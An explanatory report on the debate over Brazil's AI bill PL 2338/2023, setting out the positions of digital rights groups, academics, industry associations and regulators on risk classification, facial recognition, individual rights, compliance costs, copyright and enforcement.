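# Brazilian civil society, academia and industry in the debate over the AI bill

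## The bill and the groups that argue over it

Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence. The leading proposal is PL 2338/2023 ("PL" stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill). The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024, and it has been before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, since March 2025. Digital rights groups and many university researchers want a law that covers more AI systems and gives people stronger rights. Industry associations and technology companies want a narrower one. Members of each camp also disagree among themselves.

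### How the bill would work

The bill sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. Systems and uses of *excessive risk* would be banned. Those of *high risk* would be allowed, but the organisations that develop or use them would have extra duties. Everything else would carry only light duties. When the Senate voted, Brasil de Fato (2024), a left-wing news outlet, explained that the risk level depends on each tool's impact on human life and fundamental rights.

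For example, a firm that builds software to rank job applicants could run a *preliminary assessment* before release, its own check of which risk category the software falls into. If it found the software to be high risk, the firm would face further duties. According to Brasil de Fato, the draft that senators were negotiating in late 2024 included among these duties measures to prevent bias and an *algorithmic impact assessment*, a fuller study of how the system affects people's rights and how the firm is reducing the risks. The bill would also give the applicants rights, because it protects the people an AI system affects as well as the customers who buy it.

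The bill would divide enforcement among the members of the SIA, a national system of bodies that regulate and govern AI, rather than give it to a single new agency. The ANPD, Brazil's data protection agency, would coordinate the system. Existing authorities such as the central bank, Anvisa (health products) and Anatel (telecoms) would supervise AI in their own industries.

The original bill had 45 articles, which Senator Eduardo Gomes summarised in his *Parecer* (2024), a report to the Senate committee on AI. Gomes was the bill's rapporteur in the Senate, the legislator who writes a committee's report and revised text. Besides risk and individual rights, the articles covered civil liability, codes of good practice that companies could write for themselves, the reporting of serious incidents, penalties, and a public database of high-risk systems. Senators rewrote much of the text in 2024 but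 kept the sorting of AI systems by risk. Companies already plan around the Senate's version. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, based a guide for businesses on it, warning that Congress could still change the text.

### From PL 21/2020 to the Chamber

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck's PL 21/2020, an earlier and much lighter bill, had already passed the Chamber when the Senate turned to the subject in early 2022. According to Gomes's summary, its ten articles defined AI, set out objectives, principles and guidelines for public authorities, and left the actual regulation to the technical bodies of each sector.

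Critics objected to the speed of the Chamber's vote as well as the bill's content. IRIS, a research institute on the internet and society, complained of "exaggerated haste" and rejected the idea that light rules serve the country. It argued that fewer rules leave the market freer to steer research and investment towards private interests, and that it is subservient to attract foreign capital regardless of the long-term social and economic harm.

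In February 2022 Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for the Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020, and two Senate bills. Senado Federal's *Regulamento da Comissão de Juristas*, the commission's rules of procedure, lists eighteen members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, was chair, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur. Other members included the legal academics Claudia Lima Marques, Ana Frazão and Juliano Maranhão. Oliveira's *Commission of jurists responsible for creating the Artificial Intelligence regulation project*, written for the research association Data Privacy Brasil, reports that Bruno Bioni, one of the association's directors, also had a seat. Bioni told the opening session that Brazil should learn from the Global South as well as the North and find a model that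 fits its own social and economic conditions.

Civil society was therefore represented on the commission, but many groups were unhappy with it. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR), a coalition of digital rights organisations that then had 51 members, published an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, on 23 February 2022. The signatories welcomed the commission but pointed out that it had no black or indigenous jurists and took no account of Brazil's regions. They added that algorithmic opacity and discrimination are not questions for lawyers alone, and asked for computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists to take part. Data Privacy Brasil signed the letter even though its director had a seat on the commission.

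The signatories asked for new members, but the commission still had eighteen when it started work on 30 March. They had more success with the hearings, for which the commission's rules required the choice of speakers to take account of different sectors and of racial and gender diversity.

The jurists planned to finish in August 2022 but took until 7 December. By Gomes's count, they held twelve public hearings with 54 speakers, received 103 written submissions and produced a report of more than nine hundred pages. PL 2338, which Pacheco introduced in May 2023, drew largely on their draft.

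A temporary Senate committee on AI then examined the bill together with nine others. It approved Gomes's revised text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate did so five days later. Congresso em Foco reported that the vote was symbolic, meaning that senators did not record individual votes. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta as opponents. The Senate archived PL 21/2020, the Chamber of Deputies' own bill, in the same decision, and the deputies are now reviewing the Senate text that replaced it.

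Progress in the Chamber has been slow. Its president, Hugo Motta, ordered a special commission on 4 April 2025, with 34 full members according to Congresso em Foco (2025). The commission's work plan of 27 May lists Deputy Luísa Canziani as chair and Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, and schedules hearings from June to September, followed by a report (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025).

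A year later Ribeiro had still not finished the report. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that on 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week. Motta mentioned the unfinished report, other business blocking the agenda, and talks with the Senate. Those talks matter because any text the Chamber amends must go back to the Senate, which can accept or reject the changes. By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) by the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias.

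The elections are now over, and press coverage up to 4 December 2026 shows no vote on PL 2338. Grandi (2026) reports in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* that Motta has announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess begins on 23 December, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities. The Chamber has, however, passed another technology bill, which could put Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust rules, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026). If the December sittings end without a vote on the AI bill, the decision will fall to the deputies elected in October, who take office on 1 February 2027.

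### Who the groups are

The organisations below appear most often in the debate.

| Group | What it is and whom it represents |
|---|---|
| Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) | Coalition of more than 50 digital rights organisations, several university research groups among them |
| Data Privacy Brasil | Research association that works on data protection and digital rights |
| ITS Rio | Institute for Technology and Society, a research institute in Rio de Janeiro |
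| Lapin | Research laboratory on public policy and the internet |
| Idec | Consumer protection institute |
| CNI | National Confederation of Industry, the main body representing Brazilian industry |
| Brasscom | Association of information technology, communication and digital technology companies |
| ABES | Association of software companies |
| camara-e.net | Association for digital commerce |
| Conexis | Association of telecoms operators |
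| Conselho Digital | Association of digital platforms |

Civil society and academia overlap. Data Privacy Brasil, ITS Rio, Lapin and Idec signed the 2022 letter as members of CDR, and so did research groups from the University of São Paulo, the University of Brasília and PUC-Rio, a Catholic university in Rio de Janeiro. CDR's positions are therefore partly academic positions, and when a university laboratory and the coalition make the same argument, they may not be independent sources.

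Business groups overlap too. Brasscom's *Agenda Legislativa Prioritária 2026* (2026) describes members ranging from startups to large corporations, including foreign companies that operate in Brazil. A multinational can therefore speak both through an association and in its own name. In late 2024 Brasil de Fato reported resistance to the bill from CNI and, separately, from Google and Meta. The outlet's coverage is hostile to the companies, so it is more reliable about who resisted the bill than about their reasons.

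### What each side argues

In *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) starts with discrimination. It argues that developers must take active responsibility for transparency and diversity from the moment they conceive and design a system. Otherwise, CDR says, the country will be endorsing discrimination already built into its institutions and ways of producing knowledge, including racist and colonial outlooks. CDR also argues that regulation enables responsible use of AI and allows it to serve social welfare, innovation, education, science and a more productive public administration. It says the groups that AI harms most should help write the law.

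Industry bases its case on the need for investment. Brasscom's president, Affonso Parga Nina, presents support for the technology sector as a development strategy for the whole country rather than a favour to one industry. The association wants a predictable and secure regulatory, tax and institutional environment that keeps up with the digital economy, so that companies invest and innovate in Brazil. It reads the country's 2025 deficit of R$47 billion in telecoms, computing and information services as a sign of heavy dependence on imported software and services. On this view, a law should be clear and narrow, because every extra duty falls on firms that Brazil needs. Part of this case has support outside business. According to Gomes, the federal audit court (TCU) reviewed the AI bills in Congress and warned that excessive or premature regulation could hold back innovation. It recommended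 flexible rules that Congress and regulators can revise as the technology changes.

Both sides appeal to national development but disagree about how binding rules affect it. IRIS expects private interests, many of them foreign, to steer a market with few rules. Brasscom expects investment to go where conditions are competitive. Neither the CDR note nor the Brasscom agenda resolves this disagreement, because the trade deficit would look the same whether Brazil had too much regulation or too little local industry.

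The business side is less opposed to the bill than this contrast suggests. In its 2026 agenda, Brasscom marks PL 2338 as "convergent with reservations". It uses a harsher label, "divergent", for PL 3018/2024, a bill to regulate AI data centres. The agenda does not explain the reservations about PL 2338, which could range from drafting changes to the removal of whole chapters. Delay also creates problems for companies. Startupi, which covers Brazilian startups, described the postponement as a regulatory vacuum in which firms still had to meet the electoral court's strict AI rules for the 2026 campaign.

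ITS Rio's priorities differ somewhat from those of its fellow signatories. Like CDR, ITS Rio (2024) complained in a May 2024 technical note that Congress had allowed participation in the bill but little diversity, and said it should consult as widely as it had for Brazil's internet and data protection laws. But its comments on the text itself concentrated on subjects that industry also cares about, including research and development, small firms, startups and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products under adapted rules.

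Some participants belong to neither camp. CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, has members from government, business, civil society and academia, so people who disagree about the bill have to work out any position it takes. Artists' groups joined the debate because of copyright and followed the Senate vote closely. Caldero (2026) reported in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* that the bill would require AI developers to pay rights holders. A deputy could support that requirement without supporting the classification of AI systems by risk, or the reverse.

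## Which AI systems should carry duties, and what rights people should have

Most duties in the Senate text depend on a system's risk category, so the two sides disagree about who must check the category, which uses Congress should ban and which belong on the high-risk list. The category also determines what people can demand when, for example, a bank's software rejects their loan application.

### Checking the risk before release

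Article 12 makes a preliminary assessment optional for most organisations that develop or use AI. Those that carry one out earn credit for good practice and may get priority when the authorities check that their systems comply with the law. DataGuidance (2024), a legal information service, reported that the Senate committee made the assessment compulsory only for generative and general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots.

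In *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA Classificação de Riscos*, a briefing for deputies, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) asks for a compulsory assessment in every case, though regulators could simplify or waive it for small firms and startups. CDR argues that this duty would not affect innovation at all, because Article 1 already exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. That goes too far, since a firm with a finished product would still have to carry out the assessment before selling it. CDR wants small firms to have the same duties as large ones for high-risk products, arguing that big groups could otherwise leave risky development to small companies and buy them afterwards.

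CGI.br calls it contradictory to make the assessment optional, because a risk-based law makes firms responsible for finding and managing the dangers of their own products. A firm that skips the assessment may not know whether its product is banned, high risk or neither. CGI.br envisions a short exercise in which the firm compares its system with the lists in the law, perhaps using a regulator's template. CGI.br would let regulators simplify this check but not waive it.

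CNI's proposal would also need some check of this kind. Pastl Pontes (2025), in *Considerações Competitividade e Ecossistema PL 2.338/2023*, presented CNI's view to the Chamber that the law should regulate only high-risk and excessive-risk uses. Somebody would have to work out which uses those are. A brief compulsory check fits a narrow law as well as a wide one, so Article 12 should be easier to settle than the lists.

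### Facial recognition and the police

Article 13 bans real-time biometric identification at a distance in public places. The main example is a camera that compares the faces of passers-by with a police database. The ban has four sets of exceptions:

- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation and where no other means of proof is available
- searches for crime victims and missing people, and serious, imminent threats to life or safety
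- catching people in the act of crimes that carry more than two years in prison
- recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants and other court orders

Any use under the exceptions must be proportionate and strictly necessary, and a public official must review the system's matches. The exceptions illustrate the argument for police use, because they cover ordinary police work such as finding a missing child or an escaped prisoner.

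CGI.br answers that nobody can switch the technology on just for these occasions. A judge authorises a search after the crime, so the camera must already have been running, and catching someone in the act also requires a camera that is already on. The exceptions therefore depend on scanning everyone who walks past. CGI.br notes that officials in Buenos Aires used a system meant to find about 40,000 fugitives to obtain personal information on some 10 million people.

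Facial recognition is already widespread in Brazilian public security. CGI.br cites O Panóptico, a monitoring project of the security research centre CESeC, which counted 495 active projects in December 2025 and put the number of people potentially under surveillance at 87 million. That figure measures the cameras' reach, not how many people the police have identified or arrested.

The other objection is that the systems make mistakes. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and allied groups told Senator Gomes about a football fan whom police escorted out of a packed stadium in Sergipe after a false match. The state then stopped using the system. They also described police violently stopping a mother and son in Bahia, and cited studies that found more errors for Black people, especially Black women. Individual cases cannot show how often the systems fail. CGI.br also cites a 2025 national survey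 by CESeC and the federal public defenders, which reported few correct matches and little evidence that the technology works. More accurate software would weaken this objection, but the constant scanning would continue.

The bill also has a drafting gap that supporters of police use have reason to close. The exceptions take these uses off the banned list, but Article 14 does not expressly put them on the high-risk list. Police facial recognition could therefore fall under neither the ban nor the main duties, which CDR calls a regulatory limbo.

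CDR would delete every exception to the ban, but its redraft also adds the words "for public security purposes". Read literally, those words would narrow the ban by excluding, for example, a shopping centre's cameras, which the Senate text covers. CGI.br would also remove the exceptions from the article, but would let regulators create new ones for policing, prosecutions and missing people, after public consultation and under a separate law. Brazil's 2018 data protection law leaves public security to special legislation, which Congress has yet to pass. CGI.br's proposal is therefore closer to a ban that lasts until Congress writes proper rules than to a permanent one.

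The Senate text contradicts itself on predicting crime. Article 13 bans systems designed to use people's character or past behaviour to assess their risk of offending, but Article 14 classes predicting offences from personal profiles as high risk, which means it is permitted. CDR would move this use to the banned list, and CGI.br would strike it from Article 14. CGI.br cites Brazilian research on predictive policing and racism, including Lucena (2019) and Bahia (2024). It is concerned about a feedback loop in which software rates groups historically associated with violence as more dangerous, police watch them more closely, and the added attention makes them more vulnerable. CGI.br does not think better data would solve the problem, because it rejects treating anyone as a likely criminal before an offence has happened.

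### Harmful purpose or harmful effect

Several bans in Article 13 apply only to systems developed or used "with the purpose of" causing a listed harm, such as the production of child sexual abuse material. CDR objects that intention is hard to prove. Under this wording, a tool that generates abuse images would escape the ban if its makers had built it for something else, and they would have less reason to add safeguards.

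CGI.br cites Grok, the AI assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, as an example of the problem. In January 2026 Idec asked the government to suspend Grok over violations of the rights of children, adolescents and women, after users had produced sexualised images of people without their consent. xAI advertised "unfiltered answers", but CGI.br accepts that the company did not design Grok to make abuse images, so the ban would not cover it.

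The Senate text offers some protection here, because the same article requires developers to take measures against banned uses of their systems. CGI.br would strengthen that duty by letting the authorities classify a system as an excessive risk and ban it if an enforcement case proved that its developer had repeatedly failed to act. CDR would delete the reference to purpose, so that the ban covered any system that makes such material possible or easier to create. But people can misuse almost any image generator, so CDR's wording could ban a general tool with good safeguards. CGI.br's version avoids this by judging what the developer did, but it requires the authorities to wait for repeated failures.

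CGI.br also wants to ban systems intended to make nude or sexual images of anyone without consent. It cites a 2025 survey by SaferNet Brasil, an online safety organisation, that found 16 cases of sexual deepfakes in schools, with 72 victims in ten states. Article 13 gives adults no equivalent protection, although another study cited by CGI.br found that women make up more than 90% of the targets of sexual deepfakes.

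### The high-risk list

The high-risk uses in Article 14 include safety devices in critical infrastructure, decisions about access to essential services, tools that help judges establish facts, and emotion recognition. Regulators can add other uses that meet the criteria in Article 15 without waiting for Congress to change the law, but Article 16 requires public participation and a regulatory impact analysis first.

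CDR defends the open list because AI changes quickly. CGI.br agrees, but would require explicit technical reasons for each addition and reasonable time for firms to adapt. These conditions partly address the main argument for a closed list, which is predictability. Pastl Pontes criticizes generic definitions and unclear classification. A closed list would not solve that problem by itself, since Congress can write a vague category as easily as a regulator can.

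Telecoms operators argue that risk depends on how a system is used rather than on the system itself. *Inteligência Artificial* (Ferrari, 2025), which Conexis presented to the Chamber, gives the example of image recognition in a hospital. The same software may help diagnose patients or sort administrative documents, and assessing the software alone would miss the difference in risk. CNI makes a similar point by comparing driver assistance in cars with automated vehicles in factories.

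The Senate text accepts much of this argument, because Article 14 classifies systems by "purposes and contexts of use". Conexis would go further. It wants the algorithmic impact assessment to examine a specific context of use, and it would exclude from the law any system that runs only on a company's internal operational data, such as one that predicts when equipment needs maintenance. It would also exempt legally authorised suspensions of essential services from the high-risk list. An operator could then use AI to decide which customers to cut off for non-payment without taking on high-risk duties, even though the context makes that decision serious for those customers.

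CDR wants to keep the list open and also add to it. It would restore two items from earlier drafts, credit scoring and large-scale content recommendation. The recommendation item would cover systems that internet companies use to maximise the time people spend on a service, where these could threaten freedom of expression, access to information or other rights. CDR would move emotion recognition to the banned list, except in therapy with informed consent and human supervision. It argues that faces do not reliably reveal feelings, because people and cultures express them differently, and compares the technology to the scientific racism of the criminologist Cesare Lombroso.

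Article 77 would make it hard for even an open list to cover content recommendation. According to CGI.br, the article leaves AI systems that affect freedom of expression, such as those that moderate online content, to separate legislation. Senator Rogério (2024) had proposed a similar rule in an amendment eight days before the Senate vote. Under his amendment, only a specific law could regulate online content, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend it, in ways that might affect free expression. The rule would leave decisions about online speech to Congress rather than AI regulators.

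CGI.br wants to delete Article 77 because it considers a law inconsistent if it protects free expression but stops regulators from acting on systems that damage it. CDR distinguishes governing the AI behind recommendations from regulating platforms, but the line is hard to draw when the AI decides which posts people see. If Congress restored recommendation systems to Article 14 and left Article 77 as it is, the two provisions would conflict.

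### Rights for everyone and rights for some

Article 5 gives three rights to anyone an AI system affects, whatever its risk. These are the right to know that they are dealing with AI, the right to privacy and data protection, and the right to protection against unlawful or abusive discrimination, including the correction of biased results. Article 6 adds rights for people affected by high-risk systems. They can ask for an explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction, contest it, and have a human review the decision.

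These additional rights have limits. Explanations must respect trade secrets, and human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. Article 8 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but waives it where the organisation proves that oversight is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The organisation must then put effective alternatives in place.

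Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) rejects that waiver in a companion briefing, *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA Rol de Direitos*. If humans cannot oversee a high-risk system, CDR wants it off the market. It would also let people use the Article 6 rights against any system that has harmed them or put them in danger, because a system in a low-risk category can still do unexpected damage. Another of its amendments would give everyone a right to human review and participation in AI decisions, whatever the risk. That amendment is hard to reconcile with CDR's own view that rights should increase with risk, because it would extend one of the main high-risk protections to ordinary software.

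Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) contains three further proposals. People could object to the use of their personal data for training AI. They would have a right to be free from abusive manipulation, which the association connects with chatbots that flatter users or imitate human relationships. People affected by high-risk systems could take part in the risk assessments, with civil society organisations representing them collectively.

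CNI expects rights like these to produce lawsuits. In a presentation, Pastl Pontes lists litigation and legal uncertainty among the bill's defects, arguing that it creates user rights without focusing on the relationship with the regulator. The worry arises because Article 11 lets people defend their rights before an administrative body or in court, alone or as a group. The presentation does not estimate how many cases would follow.

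Data Privacy Brasil gives a reason not to rely on the regulator alone. Brazil's data protection law already includes a right to object, yet X, LinkedIn and Meta began using people's data for AI training by default, and the association says the ANPD has not done enough in response. The example also shows that a legal right may achieve little without enforcement. To reduce legal uncertainty, the association wants the law to set a minimum method for algorithmic impact assessments. Without one, it says, a firm acting in good faith could face a penalty for using the wrong method. In this case, more detailed duties would increase the legal certainty that CNI wants.

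Some of these rights could come through a separate bill on AI and consumers. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved it in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill includes human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination.

### A credit score under three versions of the law

Whether the list covers credit scoring matters to the whole population. Credit bureaus such as Serasa and SPC Brasil use machine learning to score everyone, according to CGI.br. The scores affect purchases on credit, mortgages, insurance and sometimes job applications. CGI.br cites 2022 academic work by Kremer and by Vilarino on how location and postcode data can lead to racial discrimination. It also cites a 2017 Idec publication, which found that Serasa's Mosaic model sorted people into groups with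 names such as "undisciplined consumers" and "excluded from the system".

This evidence shows a plausible way that credit scoring could lead to discrimination, but it doesn't measure how often bureaus give different scores to Black and white people with the same repayment record. High-risk duties would help to measure this, because bureaus would have to study the effects of their own systems.

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of a low AI-generated score, and she suspects that her postcode counted against her. The Senate text does not include credit scoring on its high-risk list. The credit bureau can skip the preliminary assessment unless its system is generative or general-purpose AI. The woman has a right to know that AI was involved and a right not to be discriminated against, but the bill gives her no right to an explanation that would let her test her suspicion. Regulators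 could change this by adding credit scoring to the list.

CDR's text would classify the system as high risk from the start. The bureau would have to assess it before release, study its effects on rights and reduce bias. The woman could demand an explanation, contest the score and ask for a human to review it.

CNI's presentation does not discuss credit scoring, so how it would be treated has to be inferred from the general proposal. If the list stayed as the Senate left it, the AI law would not cover the system, and the woman would depend on existing law. Article 20 of the data protection law lets people request a review of fully automated decisions, including those about credit, but does not require a human to do the review.

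| | Senate text | CDR's text | CNI's proposal, with the Senate's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk category | Not high risk, unless regulators add it | High risk | Outside the law |
| Preliminary assessment | Optional | Compulsory | None |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | No | Yes | No |
| Right to know that AI is involved | Yes | Yes, with information on the system's limits | No |
| Explanation, contestation and human review under the AI law | No | Yes | No |
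| Protection against discrimination | AI law and existing law | AI law and existing law | Existing law only |

CGI.br proposes wording that takes account of the industry's concern about context. It would make credit scoring high risk only where AI plays a decisive part in the result. Its version of Article 14 also exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or do not influence the decision. The score that led to the woman being refused a loan would therefore be high risk, but software that only files her application would not, nor would the system that sorts paperwork in Conexis's hospital.

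## What the law would cost, and who should enforce it

Industry wants fewer duties and a weaker central regulator, citing cost as a reason for both. A company that answers to several authorities may have to repeat work for each, so the law's cost depends on who enforces it as well as what it requires.

### The industry case

Pastl Pontes, presenting CNI's view to deputies in August 2025, objected that the bill regulates AI from its conception to its use. It also covers low- and medium-risk systems and those that never interact with people, such as driverless vehicles that move goods around a factory. CNI expects the burden to fall hardest on startups and small firms. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and impact assessments over millions of customers, but a startup with ten employees has to pay before it has sold anything. CNI predicts that investors and developers would go elsewhere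 and skilled workers would follow, leaving Brazil a consumer of other countries' technology.

ABES, the software association, had made a similar argument just before the Senate vote. According to BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote*, it called the text "even more prescriptive and restrictive" than the European Union's AI law. In an open letter, ABES and 13 other associations, including those of startups and data centres, also warned that the rules on copyright and training data could make it unfeasible to train AI in Brazil, especially for commercial purposes.

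Training large models requires data centres, which Brasscom says cost 30% more to build in Brazil than in the United States. It puts Brazil's share of the world's data centres at 1%. The cost gap exists without any AI law, though it may mean that investors need little more reason to build elsewhere. Brasscom's main proposed remedy is a special tax regime for data centres.

Neither CNI's presentation nor Brasscom's agenda estimates the cost of complying with the bill. An estimate would need the number of firms with high-risk systems, the staff time each assessment takes, and the share of the work that other laws already require. In *Diretrizes e alternativas para o debate sobre o Marco Regulatório*, an undated open letter, ABES and 35 other organisations asked Congress to carry out a regulatory impact analysis before voting on any general AI law. Such an analysis could supply the missing figures.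 Without them, industry can plausibly argue that the bill would discourage some investment, but cannot show how much.

Some businesses were content with the bill. Febraban, the banking federation, told the press before the Senate vote that the text was an "adequate and viable alternative". Banks may find the bill easier to accept than startups do, because they already follow financial regulators' rules on their credit analysis models.

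### What the Senate text asks of smaller firms

In *Complementação de voto*, a supplement to his Senate report from late November 2024, Gomes explained that the law's exemption for research and testing before release would not cover tests in real conditions. A startup could train and test a medical chatbot in its own office without new duties, but would take on those duties if it tried the chatbot on patients. Gomes rejected amendments that would have removed the design and development stages from the law entirely. He considered their inclusion part of a delicate balance between rights, legal certainty and innovation.

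CNI is therefore partly right about development. The developer of a high-risk system would have to plan for its duties well before release, because it is hard to document training data or correct bias once the system is finished.

The complaint about low-risk systems is weaker. CGI.br points out that a system that is not high-risk, generative or general-purpose carries few obligations beyond respecting the rights that Article 5 gives everyone, some of which other laws already protect. The bill would therefore require very little for the factory vehicle, which does not interact with people. CNI could still reply that a firm has to pay somebody to confirm that so few obligations apply.

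For small firms, the Senate text relies on simpler rules that regulators would write later:

- Article 7 provides for special deadlines and simpler procedures when people ask for an explanation, depending on the operator's size.
- Article 67 provides for different criteria for small businesses and startups that help to develop the national technology industry.
- Article 73 provides for simplified regimes for some research and for projects in the public interest.

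Gomes also removed a requirement for companies to appoint a person or committee to oversee their AI, so that they could decide how to organise themselves. These measures address much of the objection in principle. But a startup cannot budget for rules that do not yet exist, and if the regulator is slow to write them, the startup could face the full duties.

In *O dilema dos Guarda-chuvas*, a presentation to the Chamber, Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio proposed that the law itself exempt AI that has just left a university or started in a startup, along with low-risk AI and limited-risk AI that other rules already cover (Steibel, 2025). This would give new firms certainty, but it would also exempt some dangerous products, since a tool that wrongly rejects job applicants does the same harm whether a startup or a multinational built it.

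ABES's comparison with Europe is only partly right. In the EU, if a provider's system is in one of the listed areas but the provider thinks it isn't high-risk, the provider must document that assessment and register the system. The Senate text makes the equivalent check optional for most firms. Gomes says his version moves away from the European approach by letting regulators update the high-risk category as they learn. But the Senate text is stricter than European law on copyright.

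### Who pays when AI causes harm

Businesses also worry that a retailer would share liability with the developer of an AI system it did not make. The Senate text's liability chapter creates no special rule for this. It leaves harm to consumers under the Consumer Protection Code, and other harm under the Civil Code and special legislation. The Consumer Protection Code already makes retailers share responsibility with manufacturers in some cases, and would do the same for products that contain AI.

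In their undated letter to Congress, ABES and its co-signatories argued that Brazil needs no broad new law. They said that under this existing law, suppliers already have to compensate consumers for damage from defective AI, even where nobody was at fault, and courts can shift the burden of proof to the supplier. This also means that much of the liability would remain if Congress dropped the bill.

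The retailer's worry has a firmer basis in Article 16, which requires distributors to ensure that a system meets the law's governance measures before it goes on the market. A shop that sells AI software could count as a distributor but would have little chance of checking how the developer trained the system. CNI wants each company's obligations to match its role in the supply chain, with more flexibility for off-the-shelf software. Gomes says he also divided duties by role, especially between a system's developers and the organisations that use it. Allowing distributors to rely on the developer's documents would solve most of the remaining problem without weakening anyone's right to compensation.

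### Copyright

Developers train generative AI on large collections of text, music and images, many of them copyrighted. According to BNamericas, the version of the bill that went to the Senate committee allowed developers to mine protected works without permission only if they had obtained the works legitimately, had no commercial purpose, did not mainly aim to reproduce or distribute the works, and did not unjustifiably harm the owners' economic interests. Otherwise, the owners could forbid it. A university could therefore use AI to study Brazilian songs, but a company that wanted to sell a song generator would need the owners' agreement and would have to pay.

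Creators had campaigned for such rules. In a letter published by Pro-Música Brasil (2024), organisations from music, film and television, publishing, drama and journalism asked senators to put the rights of creators and performers into the bill. Two legal bodies also signed, including the copyright commission of the Brazilian bar association. More than 600 creators and organisations later supported the committee's version. The economic argument for these rules is that a model trained on songs or news articles can compete with the people who made them, and that creators have no bargaining power unless they can refuse to let their work be used.

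Technology companies object to the payment and to the duty to disclose which datasets they used. CNI argues that restrictions on training could make Brazilian AI unviable and increase dependence on foreign systems, and it wants developers to be able to train on Brazilian works. The threat to move abroad is more credible here than for high-risk systems. A hiring tool for Brazilian employers has to meet Brazilian rules wherever its developer is based, but a company can train a model in a country with looser copyright law and offer the product in Brazil. If the payment rule did not cover such products, only local developers would pay. If it did, companies would save nothing by moving, but Brazilian authorities would have to find out which datasets a foreign company had used.

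ABES has not always objected to payment in principle. In their undated letter, ABES and its co-signatories accepted that model training must follow copyright law, which they said already lets companies agree on use and payment by contract. Part of the dispute is therefore whether the AI law should add to those contracts. Creators can hardly negotiate a contract without knowing that a company has used their work, which is a strong argument for some form of disclosure.

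Congress could instead require payment only when a system's commercial output draws on protected works. Developers could then train without paying, but a generated paragraph or melody often can't be traced to particular sources. Congress could also let creators opt out with a machine-readable notice, such as a line of code on a website that tells data-collecting software not to copy its contents. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which takes this approach, companies may mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the rights. An opt-out costs developers little, but it makes creators responsible for protecting their own works. It also doesn't cover works that a model has already learned from, or copies on sites the creator doesn't control.

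The question was still open in August 2026, when speakers at a debate on the bill held by Congress's advisory council on media discussed whether journalists and other content producers should be paid for material that AI tools use (Senado Notícias, *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo*, 2026). Specialists and government representatives wanted the law to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026). CGI.br wants to keep the copyright section as a basis and leave room for more detailed rules later.

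### The ANPD and the sector regulators

The SIA would include the ANPD, the sector regulators, a permanent council in which regulators cooperate (Cria), and an advisory committee of experts and scientists (Cecia).

Besides coordinating, the ANPD would be able to issue binding general rules under Article 46, in collaboration with the other members, on subjects such as impact assessments and the reporting of serious incidents. Under Article 49, it could audit high-risk systems or order others to do so. Sector regulators would write the specific rules for their own industries, inspect companies and impose penalties. Anvisa, which already regulates software used as a medical device, would do this for software that reads X-rays.

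Where an economic activity has no regulator of its own, Article 47 gives the ANPD full powers as the "residual regulator". This could cover a large part of the economy. Steibel's slides list revenue at large Brazilian companies by industry. Retail comes first, with R$374 billion of the R$2.8 trillion total, while information technology and telecoms account for R$122 billion. Retail has no equivalent of the central bank or Anatel, so the ANPD would probably supervise much of the AI that shops use.

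The central authority was stronger in the first draft. The jurists' text, quoted by Steibel, made it the "central body" for applying the law and setting rules. Under the Senate text, no member of the SIA is subordinate to another, and Article 16 lets sector regulators prevail on the technical aspects of AI in their markets.

An intermediate draft from April 2024 left the choice of coordinator to the government. *PL 2338* (2024), the ANPD's comments on that draft, supported the mixed model and described the agency as the most suitable body to lead it, because data protection already cuts across the public and private sectors. The ANPD had an obvious interest in saying so, but its request for independence is easier to judge on its merits. It wanted the law to guarantee fixed terms for the coordinator's directors and freedom from hierarchical control, since the coordinator would also have to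 regulate the government's own use of AI.

Hardly anyone in this debate wants one agency to regulate every use of AI. Palma (2025), in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, a legal opinion commissioned by Data Privacy Brasil, calls a "super agency" unworkable. No single body could have the expertise or the budget to regulate uses as varied as monitoring dams, analysing medical tests and controlling traffic. Companies might also find it easier to capture one powerful agency than many. CGI.br likewise supports a decentralised system with the ANPD as coordinator.

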